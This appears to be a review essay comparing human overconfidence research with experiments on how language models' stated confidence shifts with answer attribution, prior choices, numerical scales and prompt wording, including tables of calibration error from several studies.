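If people neglect the rejected option, their confidence in a choice between two options should depend too little on how plausible they found the weaker one by itself. *Relation Between Confidence in Yes-No and Forced-Choice Tasks* (McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues, 2001) tested this prediction. In one experiment, participants gave a probability for each of 60 general knowledge statements, half of them true. They then saw the same statements in 30 pairs and learned that exactly one statement in each pair was true.

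Suppose someone gives statement A 80% and statement B 40%, and the two are unrelated. Before the statements are paired, there are four possibilities: both are true (32%), only A is true (48%), only B is true (8%), or neither is true (12%). Learning that exactly one is true eliminates "both" and "neither". The probability of A should then be 48 ÷ (48 + 8), or 86%. The calculation is simpler in odds, where the odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p):

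odds of A in the pair = odds of A alone ÷ odds of B alone.

Here the odds are 4 for A and 2/3 for B. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 6, or a probability of 86%. Although B had a fair chance of being true, confidence in A should rise because B was more likely false.

The participants did not follow this rule. McKenzie and colleagues also ruled out a model in which people keep the ratio between the two probabilities and scale them to sum to 100%, which would give 67% and 33%. Two other models remained viable. In the first, people use the correct rule but raise the odds of B to a power w, and a w below 1 means they give the alternative too little weight. In the second, people average the probability of A with the probability that B is false, again with a weight that can be too low.

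Giving the alternative too little weight does not always make people overconfident. The table uses the first of these models with w set to 0.5, for illustration.

| A alone | B alone | Correct confidence in A | Confidence with half weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 86% | 83% |
| 80% | 70% | 63% | 72% |

The person is slightly underconfident when the alternative is implausible, but overconfident by 9 points when it is plausible. Neglecting the rejected option therefore causes overconfidence mainly on questions whose wrong answer sounds right.

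The neglect may also be more reasonable than it looks. McKenzie, Wixted and Noelle (2004) proposed models of correct judgment that do not assume people fully believe what an experimenter tells them about a task. Someone who suspects that both statements in a pair might be true is right to adjust less. Any students who distrusted the coin toss in Ronis and Yates's experiment would have been in a similar position.

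### How researchers pick the questions

The wrong answer to the question about Rome and New York sounds right. Rome is warmer, and warmer cities are usually farther south, so Rome seems the safer answer. This reasoning works for most pairs of cities but fails for this one, which makes the question interesting enough to put in a quiz. If researchers collect many such questions, people will appear overconfident even if they know exactly how much to trust their reasoning in ordinary life.

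To avoid this, a researcher can define a set, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and draw the questions from it at random. Juslin and colleagues compared 35 data sets that used representative questions with 95 that used selected questions or did not explain how the researchers had picked them. All 130 data sets used two options and a half-range scale.

| | Selected questions (95 data sets) | Representative questions (35 data sets) |
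|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Share right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

People were equally confident in both kinds of questions but did worse on the selected ones, as the explanation predicts. The experiment by Ronis and Yates also fits the explanation. Basketball games aren't selected for their surprising results, and students were less overconfident about them than about general knowledge. The students were right less often about the games, and that difficulty alone would normally have made them more overconfident.

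Griffin and Tversky (1992), who held that overconfidence is a real bias, objected that representative questions also tend to be easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the difference. In an influential 1991 study, participants answered 72% of representative questions about cities correctly, compared with 53% of selected ones. Griffin and Tversky's own participants were overconfident about the populations of US states, and also about their voting rates and education levels, where they got 51% and 49% of the questions right. Keren (1997) likewise concluded that enough studies had found overconfidence with randomly drawn questions to reject the view that it is only a statistical artifact.

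Juslin and colleagues answered by matching data sets for difficulty. Among sets with an average accuracy of 65%, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for representative ones, so how the researchers picked the questions matters even at equal difficulty. Errors at the ends of the scale would produce only about 2 of the 5 points for representative questions. The other 3 could come from chance in which questions were sampled, from errors made before the choice, or from a real bias.

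They also proposed testing whether a bias is real by checking that it appears on easy questions as well as hard ones. They found no study with representative questions, more than 75% of answers right, and significant overconfidence. This counts against a large bias at every level of difficulty, but the test could miss a bias of a few points because response error lowers average reports on easy questions. When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own data for the effects of the scale's ends and chance in sampling, the fitted line still showed 3 points of overconfidence where people get half the answers right and 6 points of underconfidence where they get all of them right. They advise caution about these figures because each correction rests on its own assumptions.

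Sieck and colleagues replied in 2007 that a bias in thinking could still contribute to overconfidence even if other causes are enough to produce it. Overconfidence alone is poor evidence for or against such a bias. Only an experiment that changes how people think about the options can settle the question, and they had attempted one by asking for separate judgments. Question selection is probably the largest source of the overconfidence in traditional quiz studies, and neglect of the rejected option probably adds a smaller amount.

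Question selection cannot explain a difference between formats when everyone answers the same questions, but it makes the absolute level of overconfidence hard to interpret. The 9.8 points of overconfidence among people who chose first and used the full range may reflect which questions were selected more than a general tendency to be overconfident. The same applies to a language model's overconfidence on a benchmark written to be difficult.

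### Where the scale starts and how many options it covers

The effect of the scale depends on whether people choose an answer first. Ronis and Yates found that people who chose first were less overconfident on the full range than on the half range, as response error predicts. In data presented by Juslin, Olsson and Björkman, who reviewed 25 tasks with representative questions, people were more overconfident when they judged a preselected option on the full range than when they chose an answer themselves and used the half range.

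People also treat some numbers on a scale as words. In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000), respondents estimating risks gave "50" too often, because some used it for the phrase "fifty-fifty chance" without meaning 50%. This does little harm on a question with two options, where someone who has no idea should report 50% anyway. With four options, someone who has no idea should report 25%, so writing "50" makes them overconfident by 25 points.

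The largest format effect that Juslin and colleagues mention appears when people give a range that they think has, say, a 90% chance of containing the right number, instead of choosing an answer and rating their confidence in it. The right number falls outside these ranges much too often, and people look considerably more overconfident than in the other formats. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of this difference to random error, which affects ranges differently from single probabilities, and a modest part to people staying too close to their first guess.

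The number of options listed can also change the probability someone gives. Suppose a question asks which of four cities is farthest south. Someone's probability for New York should be the same whether the question lists all four cities or only "New York" and "one of the others". Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call it partition dependence when the probability changes, and describe it as a bias toward the "ignorance prior". This is the probability of 1/k that someone would give each of k options if they knew only how many there were.

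A simple way to write such a bias is

report = (1 − a) × belief + a × 1/k,

where a is the strength of the pull toward equal probabilities. With a at 0.2, the person reports 58% for New York when the list has two entries and 53% when it has four. The belief is the same, and the 5 points come entirely from how the questioner divided up the possibilities. The three other cities together get 42% in the first case and 47% in the second.

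Partition dependence lowers confidence in the favored option, because that option always starts at or above 1/k. It raises confidence in unlikely options, so with the same pull, confidence in a city rises from 5% to 9% on the list of four. For a favored answer, partition dependence therefore works against the selection effect, which inflates confidence more as the number of options grows. Comparing two-option questions with four-option questions mixes the two effects. An experiment can isolate partition dependence by asking about the same city each time while dividing the same possibilities into more or fewer entries, because the respondent then doesn't choose which option to rate.

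## Experiments on models: answering first, and whose answer is judged

People were more overconfident about an option that someone else had circled than about one they had chosen themselves, but language models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because experiments on models can separate choosing an answer, seeing it, and being told whose it is. An experimenter can insert into a model's reply an answer it never gave, or delete one it did give. These findings bear on whether the format distorts the report, which is the first link in the suspected chain.

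### The same answer in two turns

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these marks to change who seemed to have given an answer. Their questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. In one version, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn contains an answer such as "C", and the user then asks how confident the model is. In the other, a single user message contains the question, the same answer and the request for confidence. Six open models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, rated their confidence in all four options of every question in both versions.

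| Reading | Average rise in confidence, assistant's turn over user's | Smallest rise | Largest rise | Average rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.0 (Qwen3 30B) | 31.2 (Gemma 3 4B) | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 1.5 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 35.4 (Qwen3 30B) | 0.179 |
| Verbal category | 26.8 points | 2.5 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 46.1 (Qwen3 30B) | 0.261 |

Every model's confidence was higher in the assistant's turn on all three readings, but which models were most affected depended on the reading. Qwen3 30B had the smallest rise on P(True) and the largest on the other two. Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence hardly changed.

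Both versions inflate confidence, though it is less inflated in the user's turn. The four confidences for a question should sum to 100%, but for P(True) they summed to about 135% in the user's turn and 198% in the assistant's. For stated percentages, they summed to 243% and 315%, so the average option got 61% and 79%, respectively, instead of 25%.

Random error at the ends of the scale is too small to produce these gaps. Error of the size that Juslin and colleagues estimated for people would raise the reported probability by less than 6 points, even for an option the respondent considers impossible, and it would do so in both turns.

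The effect also appears outside multiple choice. Averaged over the six models, the rise was 7 to 20 points on math word problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the experiment, had rises of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the three readings.

### Attribution without choice

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". They suggest that a model takes an answer in its own turn as a sign that it must have been confident, since otherwise it would have answered differently. But in this experiment the experimenters placed every option in the assistant's turn, including at least three per question that the model would not have picked. The experiment therefore measures the effect of attributing an answer to the model, but doesn't test whether choosing the answer has a further effect.

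Some of the rise in confidence could be a reasonable inference from a false record of the model's choice. Suppose a model picks the right one of four options 70% of the time. Someone who knew only that the model had picked C should give C a probability of 70%, compared with 25% if they knew nothing. The model can also read the question and work out the answer again, so the recorded choice should add little information, but a model that treats the record as true will still raise its confidence somewhat.

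The averages also give rejected options three times the weight of the preferred one. In ordinary use, the assistant's turn contains the answer the model chose. The model's confidence in that answer is probably already high, which leaves less room for it to rise, so the averages may overstate the inflation that users encounter.

This is also why the result doesn't contradict the human experiments. Much of the gap that Ronis and Yates found could come from inferring a choice from noisy numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared two labels on an answer that nobody had chosen, so they had no choices to infer.

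### The user's turn as a baseline

A gap in confidence between the two turns could arise because the assistant's turn raises confidence or because the user's turn lowers it. Assistants tend to agree with users, which should raise confidence in a user's answer and make the measured gap too small. Other features of the prompts could make it too large. The assistant version asks about "your answer" and the user version about "the answer", and only the user version introduces the item as a question "(with answer)". The user version also puts the question, the answer and the request for a rating in one message. This looks like a checking exercise, and a model may have learned that answers in such exercises are often wrong.

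In a third condition, the same models rated the answers in plain text with no turns. The table shows the average ECE.

| Reading | No turns | Assistant's turn | User's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stated percentage | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Verbal category | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

On all three readings, results for the unattributed format are closer to those for the assistant's turn than to those for the user's turn. Taken at face value, this suggests that most of the gap arises because the user's turn makes models more doubtful, and that ownership adds only a little. But plain text is an unusual input for a model trained on conversations, and results differ widely between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE of stated percentages was 0.21 without turns and about 0.4 in either turn.

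Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer into the user's message before asking the model how confident it is. These models are so overconfident that almost anything that lowers their reported confidence will improve their calibration, so the change can help whichever turn causes the gap. The improvement is therefore not evidence that models judge a user's answer more objectively.

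### Attachment to a first choice

In an earlier experiment, the answer shown to the model was one it had actually chosen. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx", and asked for a final answer. This prompt also included advice from a fictitious second model, and the advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out. The hidden-answer condition can't be run on people, because they remember what they chose.

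When the advice was blank, the second prompt added no new evidence. Gemma 3 12B was almost perfectly calibrated in this case if its first answer was hidden. If the answer was visible, the model's confidence was 21 points higher than the evidence warranted, and it never changed its answer. Averaged over all kinds of advice, it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

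When the prompt said that the first answer came from another model of similar size, showing that answer made almost no difference. The model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden. This is better evidence about the baseline than the plain-text comparison, because the hidden condition shows how often the model changes the answer without seeing it. The result suggests that a model holds on to an answer because it is the model's own, and that attributing the answer to someone else has little effect. However, the test measured changes of mind, not confidence, and the other source was a model, not a user.

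The 21-point rise is in token probability, not in stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence as the probability that it would give the same letter again, which could rise merely because a model tends to continue a text consistently. To test for simple copying, they used a task the model always got right, picking which of two numbers was even, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model corrected the answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying, but it kept the wrong answer the rest of the time.

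Two later studies help explain how a displayed answer could also affect a model's stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) searched a model's internal activity for signs of its confidence. A linear readout explained about 20% of the variation in confidence just before the answer and about 75% just after it. The stated number thus seems to be a fresh evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, rather than a record of how probable the answer was when the model produced it, so presenting the answer differently could change the number.

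Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what this evaluation measures. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence, then later decided whether to give each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well confidence predicted whether an answer was right. This is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, and guessing scores 0.5. On average, AUROC was 0.16 higher when confidence was used to predict whether the model would give the answer than whether the answer was right.

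A model that only applies a threshold to a noisy estimate of correctness would also produce such a gap. In four of the models, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. For confidence given as a verbal category, the remainder still predicted the later decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). If stated confidence partly measures willingness to stand by a reply, it makes sense for it to be higher for replies in the assistant's own turn. But Kumaran's models rated only their own answers, so the experiment doesn't test this directly.

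### Confidence before and after answering

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that even a perfect judge's confidence should differ before and after answering. Before answering, the model estimates how often it solves questions like this one. Afterwards, it estimates how likely this particular answer is to be right, and it can use its own reasoning as evidence. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 70% of the time. Half of its attempts look clean and are right 90% of the time, and half look shaky and are right 50% of the time. It should report 70% before answering, then 90% after a clean attempt or 50% after a shaky one.

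The average is 70% in both cases, and for a calibrated model it has to be:

average of P(right, given question and answer) = P(right, given question).

Confidence estimates that a model gives after answering can separate right answers from wrong ones better than estimates it gives before, even if answering doesn't distort them. Only a shift in average confidence while accuracy stays the same shows that answering has inflated or deflated the confidence the model reports.

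In Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, answering did inflate it. They gave three models science questions in groups of ten. In one format, the model answered the ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. In another, it estimated how many it could get right without answering any, and answered them in a separate prompt. They also tested the usual single answer with a confidence, and a request for several guesses with a probability for each. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, averaged over nine combinations of subject and difficulty. (The averages printed in the paper for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o are swapped, as its scores for the separate subjects show.)

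| Model | One answer with confidence | Several guesses | Answer ten, then estimate score | Estimate score without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 17.2 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 16.3 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 21.7 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The last two columns are the fairest to compare, because both methods use a score out of ten. Estimating without answering gave lower confidence and a lower ECE in all three models. But on high school and college biology, where the models were right about 90% of the time, Llama and Claude were less well calibrated with this method than with ordinary stated confidence. Llama's ECE on college biology was 17.1 points with this method, compared with 1.4 for ordinary stated confidence. Much of the improvement therefore comes from lower confidence overall, which reduces ECE on hard questions but raises it on easy ones.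 However, Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's estimates followed difficulty more closely.

Newer models give the opposite result. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for a probability before and after they answered questions on facts, logic and math. ECE was lower after answering in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and domain. Most of the gains were modest. For GPT-5.4, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.32 on math and from 0.20 to 0.19 on facts. The largest change was on math, where Claude's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.50 to 0.79.

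This doesn't show that answering deflates confidence, because Kale doesn't report the direction of the errors. The prompts also differ, since Kale tells the model to consider "possible failure modes" only in the one before answering. Kale also chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of them. For a strong model on easy math, that means far more failures than usual. A model can't anticipate these failures from the question alone but might notice them in its answer, so the selection may favor the later estimate.

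Evidence from longer tasks is mixed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. Separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success from the task alone, from a partial record of the work, or from the finished code. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99% before the work and 77% after it, but only 22% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, however, were more overconfident after the work than before it.

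Claude's estimates of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three quarters of the way through. Copies of Claude that saw only the finished code estimated 61%. The actual success rate was 27%. Claude's confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so most of the doubt seems to have come from reading a long record of work in progress rather than from spotting mistakes.

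The finished code can also be used to test the effect of real authorship rather than an authorship label. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than code by other models, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. GPT's code succeeded more often, so both differences in rating are partly justified. Models were also overconfident about other models' code, so ownership can't be the main cause of their overconfidence on these tasks.

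No published experiment appears to test these conditions in combination on current models. Researchers would need to ask for confidence before the model answers, after it chooses an answer, and about an answer it did not choose. They would also need to attribute the same answers to the model, the user or nobody, while keeping the rest of the wording fixed. For now, the effect of attribution is much better established than the effect of choosing.

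### Several guesses before a probability

Asking a model for several guesses resembles asking people for reasons against their answer. Tian and colleagues asked 2023 models for several guesses and scored the one with the highest probability. The table shows the ECE for GPT-4.

| Questions | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
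| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |

The improvement is large where GPT-4 was badly calibrated and absent where it was already well calibrated. GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2 showed a similar pattern. But the extra guesses did little to improve how well GPT-4's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also rescaled all the confidences from each method with a single fitted number, which removes most of any general overconfidence. After rescaling, GPT-4's Brier score was slightly worse with four guesses than with one on SciQ (0.185 against 0.165) and TruthfulQA (0.245 against 0.227).

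*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) offers a simple explanation: listing several possible answers normalizes the confidence across them. If a model gives 20% to a second guess and 10% to a third, it can't coherently give more than 70% to the first. This can happen even if the model hasn't weighed the alternatives carefully. Partition dependence could have the same effect.

Asking reviewers to look for faults may work in a similar way. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to find bugs before estimating success, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for code that worked and 12 for code that didn't. The other two models lowered theirs more for code that didn't work than for code that did, as they would if they had found real bugs, but with 100 tasks those differences could be due to chance.

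The closest later test of asking for several guesses is in Xu and colleagues' table. Compared with asking for one answer and a confidence, asking for several guesses cut the average ECE by about 10 points for Llama-3-70B and 17 for Claude 3 Sonnet, but by only 1.5 for GPT-4o. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on 2026 models, so the size of the benefit in current models is unknown.

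## Experiments on models: the numerical scale and the wording

Unlike asking for several guesses, changing the numbers on the scale or the wording of the request does not give a model more to consider. If reported confidence changes with the scale or wording, the format is therefore the most likely cause. These experiments directly test whether the format distorts the report, which is the first step in the suspected chain.

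### Round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of math problems. In every prompt, the lowest number was defined as "no confidence at all" and the highest as "absolute certainty". On a scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its reports.

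| Model | Most common report | Share of all reports | Share right at that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% |

Rounding can't explain why these models are overconfident. Rounding a whole number to the nearest multiple of five changes it by at most 2 points, and the gaps in the table range from 10 to 29 points. Using round numbers makes the reports coarse, but the models are overconfident because the round numbers they choose are too high.

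Models still favor round numbers on scales that offer few of them. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, yet they made up 58% to 68% of the reports. Many reports fell outside this scale's limits, and for Qwen3-30B 21% were clearly outside them. Dai and Wang suggest that models favor round numbers because these are common in training text. In the two open models they examined, multiples of five dominated the token probabilities where the model gives its number. This confirms the preference but does not show where it came from.

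Some of the printed figures contradict each other. Gemini was right 79% of the time when it reported 100 and 78% of the time overall, so a report of 100 carried almost no information. With two thirds of its reports at that value, its AUROC could be at most about 0.6, even if the other reports ranked its answers perfectly, but Dai and Wang give 0.79. The gap between the most common report and its accuracy also grows by exactly 4 points from MMLU to GSM8K, and by exactly 4 more to TruthfulQA, for all six models. Each of these figures rests on a few hundred answers, so chance alone should move it by about 2 points. The exact numbers need an independent check, but the clustering of reports on round values is more credible, because *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a separate benchmark with the same result.

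### Separating right answers from wrong ones

To compare scales, Dai and Wang used meta-d', a measure that psychologists developed to study how well people judge their own decisions. It builds on d', which measures how well someone tells two alternatives apart:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. If someone answers "New York" on 84% of the questions where New York is right and on 16% of those where Rome is right, their d' is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. If meta-d' is 1.5 in this example, the ratio of meta-d' to d' is 0.75, and the ratings have lost some of the information that went into the choices.

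This calculation requires a choice between two alternatives, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also notes, but MMLU questions have four options and GSM8K questions have none. Dai and Wang use confidence in place of that choice. To compute d', they take the share of right answers with confidence above a cutoff as the hit rate, and the share of wrong answers above the same cutoff as the false-alarm rate. They compute meta-d' from the same two shares with the same formula.

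With a single cutoff, the two values would be equal and the ratio would always be 1. Dai and Wang report ratios from 0.40 to 0.97, so the cutoffs or some other step must differ, but they do not give the cutoff for d'. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used the ratio on open questions, but Cacioli then withdrew the ratio. Cacioli explains that when both values come from the same table of confidence and correctness, their ratio does not measure how efficiently a model judges its own answers.

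Dai and Wang's meta-d' still measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers at one cutoff. They rescale every report to run from 0 to 1 and set the cutoff at 0.9 or 0.95. Comparing scales therefore also means comparing different cutoffs, because a report above 0.9 is 91 or higher on the 0–100 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, and only 10 on the 0–10 scale.

By this measure, 0–20 was the best scale for all six models and for a seventh that Dai and Wang added. Meta-d' averaged 1.59 on that scale, 1.51 on 0–100 and 1.34 on 0–5. ECE was also 0.02 to 0.04 lower on 0–20 than on 0–100, but much of that improvement may come from the binning. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 on 0–100 to 0.054 on 0–20 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when each bin held the same number of answers. The same change in binning shrank LLaMA-4-Maverick's improvement from 0.033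 to 0.003. A coarser scale may help a model rank its answers, but there is little sign that it reduces overconfidence.

### Starting the scale at 60

Dai and Wang also kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60. In the table, the spread is the number of points between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the reports, calculated from the share of the scale that the reports covered.

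| Model | Meta-d', 0–100 | Meta-d', 20–100 | Meta-d', 60–100 | Spread, 0–100 | Spread, 60–100 | ECE, 0–100 | ECE, 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.38 | 12.4 | 2.9 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.12 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 1.65 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 1.52 | 1.49 | 1.18 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
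| Qwen3-235B | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.05 | 9.1 | 1.6 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.22 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Starting at 20 made almost no difference. Starting at 60 lowered meta-d' and raised ECE for every model.

Some of the fall in meta-d' could come from the cutoff, which is 96 on the 60–100 scale. Suppose a model reports only 90, 95 or 100, and gives each answer the same number on both scales. It reports at least 95 for 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and 100 for 30% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Its meta-d' is 1.09 on the 0–100 scale, where 95 is above the cutoff, but 0.76 on the 60–100 scale, where 95 is below it. AUROC would have avoided this problem because it needs no cutoff, but Dai and Wang report it only for the ordinary scale.

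However, the models did change their reports in response to the new scale; otherwise, their spreads would have stayed the same. Following the instructions exactly would have shrunk each spread in proportion to the scale. GPT-5.2's spread would have fallen from 12.4 points to 5.0, but it fell to 2.9. The other models' reports were also closer together than the shorter scale required, and they clustered near the top.

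This experiment does not test the chance floor. The 50% at the bottom of the half-range scale is a probability, but Dai and Wang told the models that 60 meant "no confidence at all", so their numbers are positions on a shifted scale. A report of 90 can therefore mean at least three things. The table gives the ECE for each reading if a model always reports 90 and 80% of its answers are right.

| Reading of a report of 90 | Probability | ECE |
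|---|---|---|
| The number is a percentage | 90% | 0.10, overconfident |
| 60 means 0%, as in Dai and Wang's rescaling | 75% | 0.05, underconfident |
| 60 means a blind guess among four options | 81% | 0.01, overconfident |

The second probability is (90 − 60) ÷ 40. The third is three quarters of the way from 25% to 100%. A model can thus look overconfident, underconfident or almost perfectly calibrated, depending on how the analyst reads the label. The prompt does not establish which reading is correct, since someone who is guessing could fairly claim to have no confidence and still be right a quarter of the time.

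The three readings give similar results near the top of the scale. GPT-5.2 was right about 81% of the time and had an ECE of 0.16 on the 60–100 scale. Because its reports were high and close together, its average rescaled confidence must have been about 97%, which corresponds to a report of about 99. On the ordinary scale, its ECE of 0.08 puts its average confidence at about 89% at most. If the printed figures are right, the higher starting point therefore raised GPT-5.2's confidence by at least 8 points under any of the three readings. This distortion by the format is larger than random response error would predict for people who choose first. No one has yet tested whether a scale that starts at a true chance floor would do the same to models.

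### Different words for the same request

Asking for confidence on a scale of 0–100 instead of 0–1 can improve a model's calibration, although both scales can express the same probabilities and should work equally well. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested four Llama models as judges that picked the better of two responses and stated their confidence in the verdict. Each judge used both scales under two sets of instructions, and the 0–100 scale gave better calibration in six of the eight comparisons. The largest improvement reduced a measure of accumulated calibration error from 0.262 to 0.185. Both exceptions came from the same judge, a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging. The paper does not report average confidence for each scale, so it is unclear whether decimals made the judges more confident or just less consistent.

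A further difficulty is that studies that change the prompt usually also change the answer whose confidence they score, according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, avoided this by having models answer first and then varying only the follow-up question about confidence. They tested 11 models on open questions with seven versions of the request:

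- a probability from 0 to 1, from 0% to 100%, or from 0 to 10
- "confidence" or "certainty" in place of "probability"
- a phrase from a list of 13, such as "Highly Likely", either written out or picked by letter

Xia and colleagues defined a robustness score as 1 minus the average standard deviation of a model's confidence in the same answer across versions of the prompt. The score was 0.913 across seven versions of the confidence question, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. Six requests that yield 95% and a seventh that yields 70% would have about that standard deviation. When they varied the instructions for answering and kept the confidence question fixed, the score was 0.986, which corresponds to 1.4 points.

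Much of that variation may come from the use of phrases. Reported confidence agreed more closely when the scale or key word changed than when phrases replaced numbers, and models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble picking phrases by letter. Converting the phrases to numbers adds to the difference, because "Almost Certain" counts as 95% even for a model that would write "100%". The "certainty" prompt, as printed, uses a scale from 0 to 10, so it may change the scale as well as the word.

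Some cases were erratic despite the average score of 0.986. Mistral-123B gave equivalent answers to a question about the element with the symbol Ti under ten versions of the answering instructions, but then stated 100% confidence after five of them and 0% after the other five.

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) compared two similar wordings on 100 factual questions. Kale asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to "rate" their confidence between 0 and 1 in one version, and to include a confidence score in the same range with their answer in the other. The two sets of reports correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, with and without web search. Kale takes this as evidence that the confidence signal is reasonably stable.

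Correlation is the wrong test for overconfidence, though, because it ignores the averages. Suppose the first wording yields reports of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the second yields 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% for the same answers. The correlation is 1, since each new report is 50 points plus half the old one, but average confidence rises from 75% to 87.5%. If three quarters of the answers are right, the model shows no overconfidence under the first wording and is overconfident by 12.5 points under the second. Kale reports only the correlations, so the two wordings may have produced the same average or quite different ones.

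Even with a correlation of 0.86, a model's two reports for the same answer can still differ. If the reports under each wording had a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the two would have a standard deviation of about 8. Small changes of wording seem to preserve most of a model's ranking of its answers, but their effect on its average confidence is less clear.

### "Is it X?" and "Is it not X?"

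A probability for "X is true" and a probability for "X is not true" should sum to 100%. This gives a test of framing that needs no correct answers. If s is the probability for the positive question and n for the negative one, the two questions imply probabilities of s and 1 − n for the same claim. The difference between them is

s − (1 − n) = s + n − 1.

Li and colleagues applied this test to 160 items, each with three possible labels, for example that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not apply, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They tested Qwen3.8-27B in two ways, by asking it to state a probability and by reading the token probability of "yes" at the start of its reply. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text.

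| Model and reading | Average size of the difference | Average difference, with its sign | Pairs with both answers above 50% or both below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 12.2 points | +5.4 points | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 29.3 points | −26.4 points | 41.7% |
| Jev | 6.4 points | +5.4 points | 6.7% |

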